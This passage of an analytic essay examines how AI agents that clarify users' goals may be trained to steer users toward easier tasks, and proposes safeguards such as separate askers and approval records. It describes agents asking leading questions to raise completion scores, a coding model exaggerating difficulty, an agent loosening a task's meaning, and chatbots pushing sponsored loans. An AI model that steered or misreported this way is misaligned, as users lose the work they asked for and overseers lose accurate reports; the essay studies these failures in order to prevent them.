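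Liability is harder to enforce in practice than in the laboratory, where the researchers removed the option of undertreating. In practice, someone has to show that the problem remained and that the expert was at fault. Erlei and Meub (2026) point out in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* that this is often impossible. Liability also gives an agent a reason to overtreat, although sellers in the experiment rarely did.

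Erlei and Meub ran the same market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing every customer and seller. In one-round games without liability or verifiability, sellers with no stated objective always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price. With liability, every customer entered the market. Verifiability was again unreliable, and over 16 rounds these sellers and their customers earned less in total with it than without. Telling sellers to maximise the combined payoff of both sides nearly eliminated undertreatment in the one-round games, but without either rule, these sellers set prices that lost them money. The researchers asked the models to find a strategy for a game, so the results may not carry over to assistants in ordinary use.

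Customers might also choose better if they could see what an expert was trying to achieve. According to Erlei and Meub, the earlier paper *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) found that human experts who cared about their customers could outcompete selfish ones by handing their decisions to a language model whose objective customers could read. A developer could similarly publish the score that its agent learns to raise. This might help an owner choose between agents, but it may not protect her once the conversation starts. In the experiment with index funds, the bank's chatbot was just as influential after the researchers disclosed the bank's interest.

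### Separating the asker from the doer

Another remedy is to have one expert diagnose and a different one treat. Greiner, Zhang and Tang tested this in a laboratory in *Separation of prescription and treatment in health care markets* (2017). Participants playing physicians overtreated patients significantly when the same physician prescribed and treated. Requiring a separate physician to diagnose and prescribe for free reduced overtreatment, but undertreatment became more common and cancelled part of the benefit. When both physicians could set their own prices, the total often exceeded what treatment was worth to patients, so they stayed away.

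Evidence from real hospitals is also mixed. Dulleck and colleagues cite research on coronary artery disease in which combining diagnosis and treatment raised costs but improved health under some conditions. An expert who also does the work may know more about what is needed.

These results are an uncertain guide for a clarifying agent. The physicians in Greiner and colleagues' experiment mostly erred by doing too much, while an agent scored on completion benefits from agreeing to a goal that is too small. Separation might remove that incentive in the same way. But undertreatment became more common in the experiment, and nobody seems to have tested whether a separate asker would make the equivalent error by setting users' goals too low.

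NVIDIA's clarifier for research tasks is a partial example of separation. It runs as its own component, on a language model the developer chooses. It can search the web to understand a request before asking the user anything. After the conversation, it passes the full log to the rest of the system, which can then work from the user's own words and the questions that prompted them.

In NVIDIA's documented design, research begins as soon as the clarifier determines that it has enough information or has used up its turns, without the user first approving a plan. A developer could add that step by showing the user a short plan of what the research will cover and leave out. NVIDIA's documentation includes no test of whether the clarifier steers users.

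Splitting the software into two parts does little to limit steering if both learn from the same final score. Suppose the shop's developer trains one model to ask questions and another to write code, and rewards both when the code delivers the agreed goal. The asker writes none of the checkout code, but it still earns 0.785 for the leading question and 0.565 for the neutral one. *Referrals in Healthcare Markets* describes a medical equivalent, in which a family doctor who receives a large payment from a specialist for each referral may refer every patient. All major Western health systems prohibit such payments. The incentive also returns if the developer never trains the asker but tries several sets of instructions and keeps the one that leads to the most completed jobs.

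The asker therefore needs its own score. For example, it could learn only from simulated users with hidden goals, never from completed jobs. It would still have to find out how hard each job would be, most obviously from the coding model. If the coding model scores better when goals are easy, it could learn to report that a repair looks hopeless, and an honest asker would pass the exaggeration on to the user. The asker could check the report by reading the code itself, but that would duplicate much of the coding model's work.

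### The form of the questions

Before naming any options, the agent could ask the owner to describe the result she wants, with a question such as "What should be different next week if this job goes well?" She might write, "Customers can pay the first time they try." The agent can then compare its later proposals with a goal it didn't suggest. This method is a proposal based on the survey experiments with lists of options. It won't help an owner who has no view yet or who skips the question.

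If the agent does offer options, it could give a benefit and a downside for each one. Zheng and colleagues wrote all their questions this way. GPT-5 produced three candidate questions for each decision, and two researchers rated them to choose the best. Participants rated the questions they answered about 8 out of 10 for usefulness. This shows that people will accept balanced questions, but the experiment can't show whether balance prevents steering because it included no one-sided questions for comparison.

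A question can also look balanced when it isn't. "The button is quick but plain, while the repair is thorough but might break your site" gives each option one benefit and one downside, but it omits the button's most important downside, that payments will keep failing. A useful check is whether the question says which part of the original request the smaller job would leave undone.

The user should always be able to give her own answer, and the agent should have to follow it or explain why it can't. As in the agenda-setter model, this limits the power of whoever writes the list of options. The agent could also add "neither of these is what I meant" to the list, since the user can choose that without having to write an alternative.

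The agent should state how difficult an option is separately from the option itself, and give its reasons. An option labelled "full repair (complex)" mixes what the owner might want with what the agent would find difficult. The agent could first ask which result she wants, then say, "I think I have about a 70% chance of repairing this. I found the failing plug-in in the logs, but I can't test it with your payment provider." She can still change her mind, and a reviewer can check the reasons against the logs. The transcript would also show whether she changed her goal before or after hearing about the difficulty. This too is only a proposal, and it depends on the agent giving an honest estimate.

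### A record of what the user gave up

Before work starts, the agent could show the owner a record of how the agreed goal differs from her first request and ask her to approve each reduction. In the checkout example, the record might look like this:

| First request | Agreed goal | Does she need to approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Fix our checkout failures" | Tell customers when a payment fails and let them retry | Yes, because payments will keep failing |
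| Nothing about repeat charges | A customer who retries might pay twice | Yes, because this is a new risk |
| Nothing about appearance | A blue button below the total | No, because this only adds a detail |

An owner who said yes to the leading question would now have to accept explicitly that payments will keep failing. The record would also reveal steering that built up over several small questions, because it compares the end of the dialogue with the beginning. A justified change of goal is still easy to approve. If the plug-in really is about to disappear, the record can give that as the reason, and the owner can approve the stopgap with one click.

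Someone still has to decide what counts as a reduction. An agent that interprets "fix our checkout failures" loosely enough will conclude that a retry button satisfies the request, much as the agent working on cattrs reasoned its way to a looser reading of "preserving". A model that isn't working on the job should therefore make the comparison, and the record should quote the first request word for word.

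Users may also approve reductions without thinking about them. People in Zheng and colleagues' study looked less critically at matters they had already answered questions about, and approving a reduction is another way of answering a question. The failure of verifiability also gives some reason for caution, since telling customers what they had bought did not stop sellers from undertreating them. But those customers had committed before the seller chose a treatment, whereas a shop owner who reads the record can still refuse. It is unknown whether she would refuse, because this kind of record has only been proposed.

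### Extra checks and prompts to re-examine

Zheng and colleagues suggest three ways to keep users alert after clarification, but tested none of them. One is to show users what the questions settled, which requirements the system checked, and which conclusions still rest on assumptions. They warn that simply marking a topic as "covered" could make users even less likely to look at it again.

Their second suggestion is for the system to run extra checks on the parts of its answer that it asked the user about, since users are least likely to catch faults there. If a shop's agent had asked how the retry button should work, for example, it would test whether pressing the button could charge a customer twice. A check that only compares the button with the agreed goal guards against careless work but not against steering. To help limit steering, it would also have to compare the result with the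 user's first request.

Zheng and colleagues also suggest prompting users to re-examine the result, for instance by comparing a proposed schedule with their requirements. Designers call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think before they accept an answer. They cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos as evidence that such prompts can reduce people's reliance on wrong advice from an AI system. In a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues, people judged flawed claims better when the system framed its explanation as a question. These studies concerned advice, not goals that people had settled in conversation with an agent.

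The agent's wording can limit steering. Asking "Are you happy with the new button?" invites the owner to say yes again, but if the agent asks "How many payments failed yesterday, and how many do you expect to fail tomorrow?", she has to compare the result with what she first wanted.

Such prompts take effort, and people tend to rate the systems that use them less favourably, even when the prompts help. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend saving them for matters where a second look is valuable. Because of the lower ratings, training or selecting agents on user satisfaction would tend to remove the prompts.

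### Developers' published rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how it wants its models to behave. In a summary of the spec, OpenAI says that its models should help users make their own best decisions, which includes "avoiding steering users with an agenda". The October 27, 2025 version covers agents that misunderstand a task, such as one that deletes every file when a user asks it to clean up her desktop. Under this version, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate (OpenAI, 2025).

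OpenAI also says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. It promises never to use system messages, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on August 18, 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. An agent that followed these rules would presumably tell the shop owner how likely its repair was to work, and correct her if she wrongly blamed her payment provider.

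It is less clear whether these rules cover steering that a model learned from its score. "Agenda" implies a purpose, but a model can ask leading questions without one. A promise to put users ahead of revenue also doesn't rule out scoring a model on completed tasks, since these seem to benefit users.

Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models is *Claude's Constitution*. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in it that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Anthropic treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave and requires any other training or instruction to be consistent with it, so it is relevant to the choice of training score as well as to Claude's individual replies.

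Published rules describe what developers intend, so someone still has to check what models do. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. Such tests could detect goal steering only if some simulated users could change their goals.

In an interview with Yashee for The Indian Express, Ryan Liu of Princeton University described a study of chatbots whose operators had a sponsor to promote. All but one of the models recommended sponsored payday loans to people in financial trouble more than 60% of the time, although they had information about how harmful such loans can be. Liu suggests rules against lying to customers and intentionally hiding a product's flaws, clear labels on advertisements, and limits on when a chatbot may advertise. The rule about hidden flaws would also suit agents that clarify a user's goal, if it covered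 flaws they leave out without intending to deceive.

### How many questions users will tolerate

Most of these safeguards give the user more to read or answer. Extra questions also quickly become less useful. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), a coding model questioned a simulated user who knew the true goal. One round of questions raised the model's success rate from 36.4% to 46.8%, but it took about three more rounds to reach 51.3%. Clarification sometimes misled the model. On variants of a set of short programming problems, one round increased the share of tasks on which its attempts agreed with one another but were wrong.

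Two well-made questions seem acceptable to most people. Only 17% of those who answered Zheng and colleagues' questions agreed that answering took extra effort. But they chose from prepared options and did not have to write out a goal or approve a list of reductions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) aims to reduce the burden on users by training models to ask better questions about software tasks, which would leave them more patience for safeguards.

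The earlier numbers give a rough idea of how much burden is worthwhile. Shop owners got an average value of 5.65 after the neutral question and 5.19 after the leading one. Suppose an approval step prevents all the steering but annoys some owners into leaving with nothing. It still benefits owners on average if fewer than about 8% leave, because 0.92 × 5.65 is about 5.19. If it prevents only half the steering, the limit falls to about 4%. A lengthy approval process could therefore do more harm than the steering it prevents.

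Developers can limit the burden on users by having the agent ask for approval only when part of the original request would be left out. The agent can choose the button's colour without asking, since the owner can easily change it later. If she will answer only three questions, the agent should use one to find out whether she wants the repair or the button, and another to confirm anything she is giving up.

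The agent shouldn't decide whether to ask for that confirmation. Some training methods deduct points for each question to spare users' time. An agent trained that way would have two reasons not to ask, since asking would lose it points and the owner might reject the easy goal. The developer can instead have the software block work on a reduced goal until the owner has seen what she would lose and approved the change.
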